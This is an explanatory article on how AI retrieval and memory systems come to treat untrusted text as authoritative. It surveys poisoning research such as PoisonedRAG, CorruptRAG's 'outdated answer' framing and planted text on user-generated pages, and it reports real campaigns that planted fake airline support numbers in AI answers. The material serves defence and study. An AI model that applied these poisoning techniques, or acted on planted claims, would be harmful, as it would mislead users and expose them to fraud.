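# Promoting untrusted information to authoritative knowledge in AI systems

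## What promotion means and the two ways it goes wrong

Promotion is the step at which an AI system begins to treat a claim from an untrusted source as authoritative, acting on it from then on without checking it again. This matters because systems built on large language models no longer rely only on what the models learned in training. They also read web pages, emails, company documents, the output of other programs and their own earlier notes, and much of that text comes from people the operator neither knows nor controls. Some of it is correct and newer than anything the system holds, but some is mistaken, out of date or planted.

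Suppose a shop's customer-service agent holds the rule "refunds within 30 days" and reads a message giving the period as 60 days. If the shop has changed its terms and the agent rejects the message, the agent is stale and turns away customers who are entitled to refunds. If the message is fake and the agent accepts it, the agent is poisoned and grants refunds the shop never offered. The message can have the same wording in both cases.

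### How outside text enters a system

One route is a search run when somebody asks a question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program called a retriever turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks out the stored passages whose vectors are closest. Lewis and colleagues used an index of Wikipedia. A language model then receives the question and those passages and writes the answer. An operator can therefore change the system's knowledge by changing the documents, without retraining the model.

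For the refund agent, the documents might be the shop's terms, its help pages and old support emails. A basic search of this kind measures only how similar each document is to the question, and last year's terms are as similar to a question about refunds as this year's.

The other route is persistent memory, the notes that an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a directory of files that persist between sessions and that the company's Claude models can create, read, update and delete. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways content enters such a store: a user's explicit instruction, the agent's own summary of a dialogue, something the agent observed while working (such as a web page), and memory that another agent shares. Only the first involves a person deciding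 that the agent should keep the content.

An error in memory also lasts longer. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, contrast static RAG, where an error stays within a single retrieval step, with memory that an agent keeps rewriting, where errors persist and accumulate. This slightly overstates the difference, since a bad document stays in the index and can be retrieved again for the next similar question. But an agent with memory constantly does something close to writing its answers back into its own documents, which a RAG system does not normally do.

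### The status of a claim

A candidate is a claim that the system has recorded but neither promoted nor rejected. A quarantined candidate is stored where it cannot influence answers or actions. Authoritative knowledge consists of the facts and rules the system acts on without checking them again.

Published designs draw these lines in slightly different places. The multi-agent system in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) has an archive for raw logs and unreviewed notes, which never go directly into a model's input, and a "canonical" class that may steer the system. An intermediate class holds hints and procedures that may enter the input once the system has summarised and filtered them. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) sorts the memories it admits into five channels, from constraints that the model must follow down to uncertain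 context, and drops every other memory from the input. This exclusion is what makes a quarantine, because the model can still read and use a doubtful claim that carries a warning label.

Some claims are facts, which describe how things are ("the parcel arrived on 3 May"), and others are rules, which state what should be done ("refund within 30 days"). *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2027) makes a similar division between general and normative knowledge. Observation, broad consensus or reasoning can support general knowledge. Normative knowledge, which in the paper includes product terms and customer-service rules as well as laws, is correct only relative to an issuer, a version, a date and a scope. Observing the world can't settle whether the refund period is 30 or 60 days, because that depends on what someone with the authority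 to set it has decided.

So besides the number 60, the refund agent needs to establish from the message who issued the change, when it takes effect and which orders it covers. A genuine message can also lead to a false promotion, for example if it covers only online orders and the agent stores it as the rule for every order.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of resolving version and scope on about 73,000 official documents and 200 questions. A system that did this by explicit rules before writing an answer scored 97.7, against 88.1 for a hosted search service without such rules. The two systems also used different retrievers, indexes and language models, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the rules.

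### Systems with no promotion step

Many systems have no separate step for deciding whether to promote information. In a plain RAG system, a passage that ranks high enough goes straight into the model's input, and the model answers from it. Wang and colleagues describe "upload the documents and ask" as a common default now that hosted services handle the indexing. Under that default, retrieving a passage effectively promotes it, and attackers who can get a document into the index can exploit this.

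Storing text can have the same effect. At the start of every conversation, Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, loads instructions that people have written for it alongside notes that it has written itself from users' corrections and preferences. Claude treats both as context, not as enforced settings, so developers who need a hard block have to build it outside the model. OpenAI moved ChatGPT in a similar direction in April 2025. Saved memories had relied on strong cues, such as a user's request to remember a trip, but the newer process also curates memories automatically in the background from the chat history.

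Research systems are often no stricter. Lam and colleagues compare 23 recent memory designs, and the column on safety and access is blank for more than half of them. Several of the remaining entries concern privacy or access rather than whether a memory is true.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which teams of six agents used a shared store for six rounds. Another instance of the agents' language model then answered questions from the store alone. A policy could promote a claim, ask for more evidence, keep the claim private or abstain, and only promotion changed the store. The experiment also tested Mem0, an existing memory layer that removes duplicates whenever an agent writes. Without a policy in front of it, Mem0 rejected nothing and ended up holding a false belief in 50 to 62% of runs,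 depending on the model, almost exactly as often as a plain store did. Removing duplicates had mostly merged new false claims into false beliefs that were already there.

When the store held a false belief and nothing to contradict it, the answering model asserted that belief in 97 to 99% of probes. In a system that answers from memory alone, anything stored is in practice authoritative.

Promotion can also happen gradually. Lin and colleagues point out that when an agent condenses a poisoned entry into a general lesson, the lesson may gain retrieval priority and apparent authority that the original lacked. For example, "A customer mentioned 60 days" becomes "the refund period is 60 days" without anyone approving the change.

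### False promotion and refused updates

False promotion gives authoritative status to a claim that is false, out of scope or planted. The opposite error is refusing a true update, which leaves the system with stale knowledge that was once true but has not been corrected. Both errors can happen without an attacker. OpenAI reports that saved memories tend to go stale over time. For false promotion, *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) studies ordinary mistakes that a language model makes while taking notes, such as recording a graduation in 2015 when the source gives 2012. The wrong note is as relevant, novel and recent as the right one, so a filter that looks for useful memories will not catch it.

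Their remedy also shows why reducing one error can increase the other. Before the agent stores a candidate, a language model gives it five ratings from 0 to 1 for how strongly the source text supports it. The system stores the candidate if the average reaches a threshold, which Zhang and Li set at 0.7. Raising such a threshold keeps out more false claims, but it also keeps out any true claims whose scores fall in the same range.

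Zhang and Li tested the gate on long conversations into which they had planted 50 correct facts and 50 copies with one detail altered. Storing everything made half of these claims in memory false. With the gate, the false share fell to 34.1%, but only 58% of the correct facts (about 29 of 50) got through, along with about 15 of the 50 altered ones. On a second set of conversations, with 41 pairs and the same threshold, the gate let in about 22 altered facts and 38 correct ones, so it refused a smaller share of the claims but left a larger share of false ones in memory.

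The false-promotion rate, the share of promoted claims that should not have been promoted, depends on what arrives as well as on the gate. Let *q* be the share of false claims among the candidates, *f* the share of false candidates that the gate promotes and *t* the share of true candidates that it promotes. Then

false-promotion rate = *qf* / (*qf* + (1 − *q*)*t*).

The first test had *q* = 0.5, *f* = 0.30 and *t* = 0.58, which gives the 34%. With the same gate, the rate would be about 5% if one candidate in ten were false and about 82% if nine in ten were. A rate measured on one stream of documents is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another. Definitions also vary. In one of their tests, Li and colleagues use the same term for something close to *f*, the share promoted among the claims that a policy should have withheld.

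Reducing one error usually increases the other, but not always. On short, unambiguous texts, Zhang and Li's gate kept every correct fact and cut the false share to 1.2%, because the scores of true and false claims hardly overlapped. They regard that figure as an upper bound. Rejecting more claims without better evidence does little to reduce the false share. On the same texts, a filter that discarded 40% of claims at random lost 40% of the correct facts and left the false share at 49.3%.

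Real updates are probably harder to handle than these tests suggest. Zhang and Li loaded the correct facts into memory before the conversation tests, so correct claims agreed with what the agent already held. A genuine change to the refund period would contradict the agent's memory, so a gate that favors claims consistent with memory will tend to refuse it, even though this is the kind of message the shop most needs its agent to accept.

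Designers can reduce the conflict by adding a third outcome, referral to a person. In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) compared several policies on 120 candidate memories from their own project's agent records. Of these, 67 were safe to promote by human judgement and 53 were not. The counts below follow from the rates they report.

| Policy | Safe claims promoted (of 67) | Unsafe claims promoted (of 53) | Sent to a person |
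|---|---|---|---|
| Promote whatever recurs | 67 | 53 | 0 |
| Check source and scope | 66 | 39 | 5 |
| Let a language model (GPT-5.5) judge | 65 | 7 | 45 |
| Discount dependent evidence | 30 | 1 | 83 |

The strictest policy let one bad memory through and promoted fewer than half of the good ones. It sent the rest of the good ones to a reviewer, along with most of the bad ones. In the refund example, the 60-day message would wait in a queue while the agent kept quoting 30 days. The language-model judge did well on both errors, though it still sent more than a third of the candidates to a person. These results come from one small set of records from a single project, so the ordering of the policies is more reliable than the exact figures. How strict a policy should be depends on which error does more harm, and that differs from rule to rule.

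### Origins in computer security

Computer security researchers faced this problem decades before language models existed. Kenneth Biba described it in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, at a time when existing models controlled who could read secrets. He asked how to keep unreliable programs and data from corrupting reliable ones, and gave every program and data object an integrity level.

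Under his strict policy, a program may read an object only if the object's level is at least as high as its own, and may change an object only if the object's level is no higher than its own. If a program reads A and then writes to B, it follows that

level(B) ≤ level(program) ≤ level(A).

The inequality carries over from one program to the next, so information can never end up at a higher level than where it started, however many programs pass it along.

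Biba acknowledges that the strict policy makes many objects unreadable. A refund agent with the right to edit the shop's rules could not open a customer's email, or even a genuine notice of the 60-day period if it came through the same mailbox. Biba considered two looser policies. In the "low-water mark" version, a program may read anything, but its integrity level drops to the lowest level of anything it has read, so an agent that opened one email would lose the right to edit the rules until somebody restarted it. In the "ring" version, a program may read anything and keeps its level, but must itself check what it reads. Most agents with a writable memory resemble the ring version, with any checking done by a language model.

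A workable system needs a controlled exception to the strict policy, usually called endorsement. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, 2006) builds this operation into a small programming language, where it raises a value's integrity label without changing the value. The paper is mainly about releasing secrets, but its condition that an attacker must not control whether endorsement takes place applies just as well to knowledge. Its checking rules reject any program in which untrusted data determines whether something is endorsed. The refund message may supply the number 60, but a line in it that reads "approved by management, update your records" must not be able to trigger the endorsement.

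*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai et al., 2026) applies endorsement to agent memory. Text from outside stays untrusted until a user, or a model acting as verifier, confirms the exact value displayed. Trust here concerns where a value came from and who authorised it, not whether it is correct. If a manager confirms a forged 60-day notice, the agent is poisoned even though the mechanism worked as designed.

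## Measuring the threat to retrieval: what planted documents can do

If the shop's agent answers directly from whatever its search returns, a forged refund notice can shape its answers without a manager's confirmation. Security researchers use the term "knowledge poisoning" for planting false content where a system will retrieve or store it as knowledge. They usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the system gives the answer or takes the action that the attacker wanted. Published rates for retrieval systems range from almost zero to 100%. Much of this variation arises because the tests differ in how many correct documents compete with the planted ones and in whether the planted text is certain to reach the model.

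### Being retrieved and changing the answer

In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues derived two conditions that a planted document has to meet. The retriever must rank it among the few passages that go to the language model, and the model must then give the attacker's answer instead of the correct one. Let *r* be the share of attempts in which the retriever returns the planted document, and *a* the share of those in which the model then gives the attacker's answer. Provided the system never gives that answer without the document,

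attack success rate = *r* × *a*.

Meeting one condition can make it harder to meet the other. In one test, the system answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset using 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The search always retrieved planted text that closely matched a question but asserted nothing, yet this text succeeded for only 3% of the questions. The search never retrieved text optimised only for its effect on the model, which succeeded for 2%. Zou and colleagues therefore gave each planted passage one part aimed at the retriever and another aimed at the model.

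Plain false statements, with no part aimed at the retriever, still succeeded for 69% of these questions and for every question in HotpotQA, a second set about Wikipedia. So someone who writes a clear falsehood on the right topic has a good chance of succeeding.

Zou and colleagues chose 100 factual questions for each of three collections, which held 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages, and planted five passages per question. In the main test, the attacker could not read the collection or query the language model, and in the harder version could not access the retriever either. Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively. Across eight models, the rate was between 88 and 99%.

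Millions of passages on other subjects gave no protection, because they never ranked near the top for these questions. The retriever returned five passages per question, the same number the attacker had planted. On Natural Questions, 96% of the passages it returned were planted, so the model rarely had a genuine passage to compare them with. The result is strong evidence that planted text can be retrieved, but much weaker evidence about how a model chooses between a false document and a true one. The attacker also knew the exact wording of each question, which someone attacking a shop's agent would have to guess.

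### From five documents to one

Planting five passages per question takes effort and gives defenders more to notice. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, limited the attacker to one passage per question. Under that limit, PoisonedRAG succeeded for 52 to 83% of questions, depending on the collection and on which of four OpenAI models wrote the answer. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded for 84 to 98%.

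The CorruptRAG document presents the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as the latest. The four genuine passages next to it then look like further examples of the outdated view, which gives the model a reason to discount them. The attack succeeded about as often when the system retrieved 30 passages as when it retrieved five.

A genuine notice of the 60-day refund period would have the same form, because it has to explain that older pages giving 30 days no longer apply, so a model cannot simply disregard every document of this kind. These documents also contain no hidden command for a filter to find. A language model set to detect attacks caught 95% of planted documents that gave the system orders, but only 10% of CorruptRAG's.

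Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, made the supposed update more elaborate. Their single document acknowledges the accepted answer, recounts invented events that overturned it, and attributes the new answer to a list of institutions. It succeeded for 61 to 91% of questions on four small models (4 to 8 billion parameters), and equalled or beat the best earlier attack in every comparison, by up to 11 percentage points. Asking for 25 institutions instead of five made little difference. All the attributions came from one author, so a system that treated each institution as separate support would be counting a single source many times.

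Lu and colleagues did not search the full collections, which affects how well their figures apply to a real system. For Natural Questions, their index held only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside the 100 planted ones, so nearly half the index was planted. For HotpotQA, the planted share was a third. In both cases, the search returned at least one planted document for every question. For the third collection, MS-MARCO, which consists of web pages, the index held 9,139 genuine passages. The search returned a planted document for only 66% of those questions, and the attack's success rate fell to between 61 and 63%. By the formula above, a model that received a planted document adopted its answer more than 90% of the time, so most failures occurred because the search did not return one.

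A planted document's rank among the retrieved passages mattered less than its content. On Natural Questions, a planted document ranked first for 90% of questions under PoisonedRAG and 47% under ToxicRAG. Yet with the same Llama 3 model, PoisonedRAG succeeded for 32% of questions and ToxicRAG for 88%. These are single runs of 100 questions without error margins, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

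### Why competing correct documents matter

Most standard question sets contain few documents that answer any one question. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked 50 questions from Natural Questions, most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five. A planted document in such a collection therefore competes with few relevant passages.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks on five standard question sets and on ten enlarged versions, which added medium or large numbers of more documents containing the correct answers. Seven of the attacks are designed to produce a specific wrong answer. The other six are designed to make the system refuse to answer, either for chosen questions or whenever a trigger phrase appears. The system retrieved five passages and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write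 the answer.

The attacks succeeded far less often as the number of correct documents grew. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the share of retrieved passages that the attacker planted. The retrieval scores imply five planted passages per question, so these results don't show how CorruptRAG performs with only one. One of CorruptRAG's two versions follows a fixed template, and in the other a language model has rewritten the text to read like ordinary prose.

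| Attack | Question set | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions | 62% (96%) | 11% (48%) | 3% (19%) |
| CorruptRAG, template | Natural Questions | 89% (86%) | 14% (7%) | 0% (0%) |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | Natural Questions | 88% (95%) | 50% (40%) | 20% (17%) |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | MS-MARCO | 96% (95%) | 66% (69%) | 44% (48%) |

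Extra correct documents lower both *r* and *a*. They take places among the five retrieved passages, and the template version of CorruptRAG failed because hardly any of its documents were retrieved from the enlarged collections. They also give the model evidence against any planted text that is retrieved. PoisonedRAG's documents still filled almost half of the places after the medium expansion, but the attack succeeded for only 11% of questions. The rewritten version of CorruptRAG filled fewer places and succeeded for 50%, so a document that gives reasons to disregard the competing ones remains dangerous when it is outnumbered.

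Zhang, Chen and colleagues saw a similar difference in tests on Natural Questions when they added correct documents. The success rate of single-document PoisonedRAG fell from 69% to 14%, while the rates for the two versions of CorruptRAG fell only from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues conclude that enriching a collection with relevant documents is a simple, passive defence. That is plausible for settled facts that many sources record independently. But a shop's refund period may appear on only one page. Just after the shop changes its terms, old help pages and emails that give 30 days would compete with the genuine notice and probably hold it back. These experiments did not test that case, because the added documents always supported the true answer.

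Attacks were weaker in multi-turn conversations, because the system rewrote each question using the earlier dialogue and the planted text matched it less closely. Systems that searched only when necessary were also harder to attack. All ten language models in a separate comparison were vulnerable, although Anthropic's Claude was markedly more resistant than the others. The seven defences gave partial protection at best, and those that screened documents for unusual text had almost no effect.

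### Tests that guarantee exposure

Some experiments set *r* to 1 and measure only what the model does next. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) did this with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as items and the links between them. The graph described a company's software in 42 million items, such as functions and the other functions they call. An agent sends such a database a precise query and receives whatever matches, rather than searching by similarity.

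For the main test, the researchers invented a function that cleans user input before it reaches a database. This protects against SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input. The function did not exist in the real software. The researchers gave each model a query tool that returned the false record and asked whether the risk of SQL injection had been dealt with. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each had 30 attempts. One attempt timed out, and the models accepted the false record in the other 269.

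The wording of the question accounts for part of that result. A yes-or-no question leaves the model little room to hedge, and when the researchers asked three of the models for an open-ended security analysis instead, the acceptance rate was 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scoring also matters, though less, because the researchers counted answers with caveats as acceptance. A stricter count lowers the main figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 100% to 80%. Still, "is this true?" is a common question to ask an agent.

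The models did reject some false records, but because of their content, not their origin. Three models never accepted a record whose invented function had a suspicious name. They accepted a record with a reasonable function name but other warning signs in 15 to 32% of attempts, and one with a proper function name every time. Records that recommended obviously insecure code also had low acceptance rates, from 0 to 20%. A fake refund period of 60 days would not look suspicious in this way, since many shops offer one.

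In another test, the attacker only changed the properties of an existing item, making a function appear to have passed a security review. Three models accepted the change in 97 to 100% of attempts. Showing them the record before and after the change made no real difference, because they took it for a normal software change. A version history therefore gives little protection against unauthorised changes to existing records.

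How the false data reached the model could also affect whether the model accepted it. GPT-5.1 never accepted it as text in the user's message but always accepted it as the output of a tool. The two other models in this comparison accepted it almost every time either way. A safety test that pastes false passages into a prompt may therefore miss a weakness that appears once the model works as an agent.

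These rates apply only after somebody has altered the database. In the system that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested, all agent sessions shared one connection with write permission, so any logged-in user could have altered the data. Making the connection read-only prevents users from altering it this way. Giving the agent a second tool to check the claim cut acceptance from 100% to between 0 and 25%, because the agent could then find a contradiction. Instructing the model to be careful had no effect.

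### Finding a page on the open web

An attacker can write almost anything on the web but cannot make a search engine return it. Deep-research agents, which split a question into many searches and write a report from the results, with sources, appear to make the attacker's task even harder because nobody outside the system knows in advance what they will search for.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that these agents retrieve the same pages for different questions. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Sites with user-generated content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17 to 23% of the pages. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each system retrieved at least one of these pages for two or more questions. One video appeared in the results for 11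 questions about competing products.

The attack added about 13 words recommending an invented business or product to the most frequently retrieved of these pages. A program between the agent and the search engine inserted the words into the page's short extract in the search results, leaving the real web unchanged. It did this only when the search had returned that page without intervention, so the test measures both *r* and *a*. The table shows the results for one altered page per topic.

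| System | Altered page retrieved | Report cites the page | Report names the invented entity | Names it, if the page was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 55% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 34% | 22% | 38% |

According to the abstract, 38 to 51% of reports cite the planted text. In the detailed results, that range appears in the last column, which includes only runs in which the page was retrieved. Over all runs, 22 to 37% of reports named the invented entity. That is well below the rates for PoisonedRAG, but the attacker here changed one sentence on one page without knowing what anyone would ask.

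The rate depended heavily on the subject. When the altered page was retrieved, 45 to 100% of reports about alternatives to a roadside assistance club named the invented service. For cryptocurrency investments the figure was 0 to 30%, which the researchers tentatively attributed to the models being more sceptical about an unknown currency. Two food-supplement topics produced almost no exposure because few user-written pages were retrieved for more than one question.

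Burying the planted text in a long discussion weakened the attack only a little. In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the end of up to three of them. Those words made up 0.5 to 4% of everything retrieved. The invented entity appeared in the reports from 30 to 53% of the runs that retrieved an altered thread, and from 18 to 31% of all runs.

Some features of the design helped the attacker. The researchers chose their target pages from the agents' own search records for the same questions, whereas a real attacker would have to approximate those records with ordinary searches. They also did not measure how long a planted comment would survive before a moderator removed it. However, placing the planted text at the end of a page worked against the attacker. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, so the rates may not hold for stronger models.

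After a draft of the study attracted publicity, moderators of Reddit communities for medical supplements reported that people were already attempting such manipulation. The researchers then ran 460 questions based on posts in such communities, planting a recommendation for a nonexistent compound. Retrieval returned the planted text for 99 questions, and 46 of the 460 reports (10%) named the compound. These questions were more varied than the earlier ones, so a single page was retrieved for fewer of them.

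The obvious remedy is to stop using pages that anyone can edit. The researchers blocked eight such sites in Co-STORM and ran all 176 questions again. The average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and citations from 14.9 to 12.9, because the system did not search further to replace the blocked pages. An automated score of report quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.30 to 4.26.

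The measured loss is small, but Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov still describe blocking as harmful to quality. They argue that the score mostly reflects the language model's writing ability and would barely change if answers lost first-hand experience. These numbers are consistent with either a small loss in quality or a larger one that the score misses. Someone asking how to cancel a difficult subscription may well learn more from other customers than from the company.

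Commercial products differ widely in how often they cite user-written pages. On the same questions, 12.1% of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research pointed to such pages, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI Deep Research, which cited three in 176 reports. Citations show only part of what a system has read, so OpenAI's product may have used user-written pages without listing them. The researchers did not attack either product, because that would have meant planting false text on the live web.

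### Cases in deployed products

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain planted a harmless false claim about himself on the live web. He spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website that declared him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a championship he had made up. He was following up a tip about manipulating AI tools, as he explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Within a day, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Google's Gemini, the AI Overviews in Google Search and OpenAI's ChatGPT were all repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

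Germain chose a topic with no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that it had practically no search traffic, which made it easy to dominate. The products' training data also contained nothing that contradicted him, and Futurism notes that this is when they turn to the web. His page was both the best match for the question and the only evidence on it, much like the planted passages in the original PoisonedRAG test. One invented claim is not enough to rank the four products, though Claude's resistance is consistent with the comparison of models by Zhang, Xin and colleagues.

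Criminals have used the same weakness to make money. In December 2025 the security company Aurascape reported a real campaign, which it believed was the first, to make AI systems recommend fraudulent phone numbers as airlines' official ones. The attackers had spread the numbers across hacked government and university websites, blogs, video descriptions and reviews.

By September 2026 such campaigns had grown well beyond airlines. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* reports that three Israeli researchers had found active attacks using the names of 374 well-known brands, including banks and travel platforms, with thousands of new posts appearing every day. People who call the planted phone numbers reach a professional-sounding call centre that overcharges them. Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, a Serbian report on what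 appears to be the same campaign, calls it Dark Sourcery and reports tens of thousands of planted pages. When the researchers rang some of the numbers, the people who answered offered help with a booking or a bank account before the conversation could turn to card details. The number of victims is unknown.

Airlines and banks publish their real phone numbers, so a correct document normally exists here, unlike in Germain's test. The attackers overcome it by putting the same number in many places, so that it looks well supported, and by answering narrow questions that the official pages may not cover. Travel Noire's *Scammers Are Manipulating Google's AI Search Results To Target Travelers* describes a search about problems with Swiss International Air Lines for which Google's AI Mode recommended a "primary US escalation line" that led to scammers. The number came from the hacked website of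 a fertility clinic. Other planted numbers were on pages of the University of California, Merced, and the US federal government. Blocking Reddit would not have stopped any of these, and trusting university and government addresses would have let some of them through.

The Points Guy's *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026) describes how Marcia Hannon nearly lost $4,500 in July 2026 while trying to change a flight for six elderly travellers. The airline's number on their tickets was disconnected, and she had waited more than an hour for its online chat, so she called a number that Google displayed and signed a form. The scammers then tried to charge her card, but American Express flagged the payment before it went through. The article does not make clear whether the number came from an AI answer or from the ordinary search results, and planted pages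 had reached both.

The companies have been slow to treat this as a security problem. According to Globes, Google told the Israeli researchers that misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its vulnerability reporting programme. It later told The Points Guy that it was strengthening its systems against spam. OpenAI closed the researchers' report as "not reproducible", saying that a model's answers vary from one query to the next.

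This kind of variation is normal for an attack that works. In the Cornell Tech tests, one altered page changed 22 to 37% of reports. If a planted number appears in 30% of answers, a reviewer who asks the question once will miss it 70% of the time. A reviewer who asks five times will still miss it about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and would have to ask nine times to bring that below 5%.

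## Measuring the threat to memory: how unverified remarks become stored facts

If an agent saves something from a page it read once, that page can affect its behaviour weeks later. The agent rarely saves the original wording. In many products, a language model rewrites the text for storage, which can turn a rumour or passing remark into a statement of fact.

### From conversation to stored fact

Mem0, the memory layer that rejected nothing in the experiment by Li and colleagues, uses a now-common design. After each turn of a conversation, a language model extracts short statements from it. Mem0 compares these with what it already holds, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and saves the result in a vector database. When the user sends a later message, Mem0 searches for the statements closest to it in meaning and adds them to the agent's input. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner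 and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup that added ten at a time. The agent works from those statements without seeing the conversation they came from.

The extraction step can remove signs of doubt from a remark. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) gives an example instruction for extracting short, standalone statements that a later agent can rely on. To make a remark stand alone, the model tends to drop who said it and how sure they sounded. In one test, a user complained about a broken coffee machine and added that "Alice made admin last Friday". Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", which reads like an official record.

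The later search ignores doubt, even though the stored vectors still contain it. Kwon found that a simple classifier could perfectly separate hedged from confident statements using only their vectors. But "probably an admin" was about as similar to the confident version (0.91, where 1 is the maximum) as a confident paraphrase was (0.90). A search by similarity therefore returns hedged statements as readily as confident ones.

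Kwon compared two products, Mem0 and LangMem, with a control that saved every turn word for word. Each store received ten notes claiming that Alice, who actually had "viewer" access, was now an administrator. Both products turned all ten into statements of fact, and the control turned none. However, this measure is based on whether the stored text still shows that somebody said it, and the control passes automatically because it puts "user:" before each turn. The published test remarks were also casual rather than doubtful, and one of them begins "Just confirming". The gap between 100% and 0% therefore mainly reflects lost attribution. A second measure was whether the stored text contained words of doubt. With each of four extraction models, it contained none in four or five of five cases, but the remarks had contained few such words to begin with.

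A smaller test of a third product, Zep, did use hedged remarks. Zep keeps facts in a graph that tracks changes over time. For 12 invented people, it never recorded "probably an admin" as a definite fact, but it recorded a rumour as fact in 11 cases and dropped the attribution in all 12. It also kept the original message, so a later check could still recover what the user had said.

### Wording matters more than the named source

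Kwon then put different versions of the false claim directly into the memory of an agent that controls access to company resources. The agent could grant a request, deny it or escalate it to a person. The table shows how often five models wrongly granted Alice's requests.

| Text in memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
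| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, according to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, according to a forged "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Rumour has it that Alice is an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded as admin but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

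The mix of requests determines the 81% figure, which means the agent granted every request the false claim would justify. Expressing doubt in the sentence itself had a large effect, while naming a source, whether an anonymous user or an official system, had almost none.

Not every expression of doubt worked. "Reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models and only a small effect on Llama. When explaining why they granted these requests, GPT-4o-mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt. Claude Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of 19 cases but still granted access. More capable models may do better. Across three kinds of hearsay wording, GPT-5.4 wrongly granted 5% of requests, and GPT-4o-mini wrongly granted 54%.

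The pattern also held for an agent that approves spending, which approved the same number of excessive expenses whichever source the memory named. When the memory understated Alice's access, the three models tested refused every legitimate request, so a tendency to approve requests does not alone explain the results.

In these tests the agent had no other information about Alice's access, and a company might well want it to act on a plain record. Kwon acknowledges that calling the grants unauthorised is a choice made for the experiment. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the 81% figure.

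### Warning labels and a second source

An obvious remedy, marking such memories as unverified, reduced errors in one test. With records that Mem0 had stored, all five models wrongly granted 72% of requests without the label and between 28 and 52% with it. In a separate test, memory held a flat false claim, and the label left its confident wording intact. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen wrongly granted 77% of requests with or without the label.

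Instructing the agents not to trust the memory, and to escalate if a decision depended on it, stopped the wrong grants on all five models. But the agents also escalated every request when the memory was correct. The instruction had not made them better at telling correct memories from incorrect ones, and somebody else would have had to make every decision.

Access to a company directory solved this problem. The three models that could compare the memory with the directory decided every request correctly without escalating any, even when the memory carried no warning. The directory was always right, though, so the experiment does not show what happens when a second source is out of date or was copied from the memory.

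Kwon also instructed the model, at the extraction step, to keep any doubt or attribution in the stored sentence. For hedged remarks, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, while escalations rose from 35% to 70%. Confident statements stayed confident and usable. This helps when the speaker is honestly uncertain, but an attacker can get around it by stating a lie confidently. Storing conversations word for word without a warning label made only Claude Sonnet more cautious, and the other four models still wrongly granted 72% of requests.

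### A correction the agent never saw

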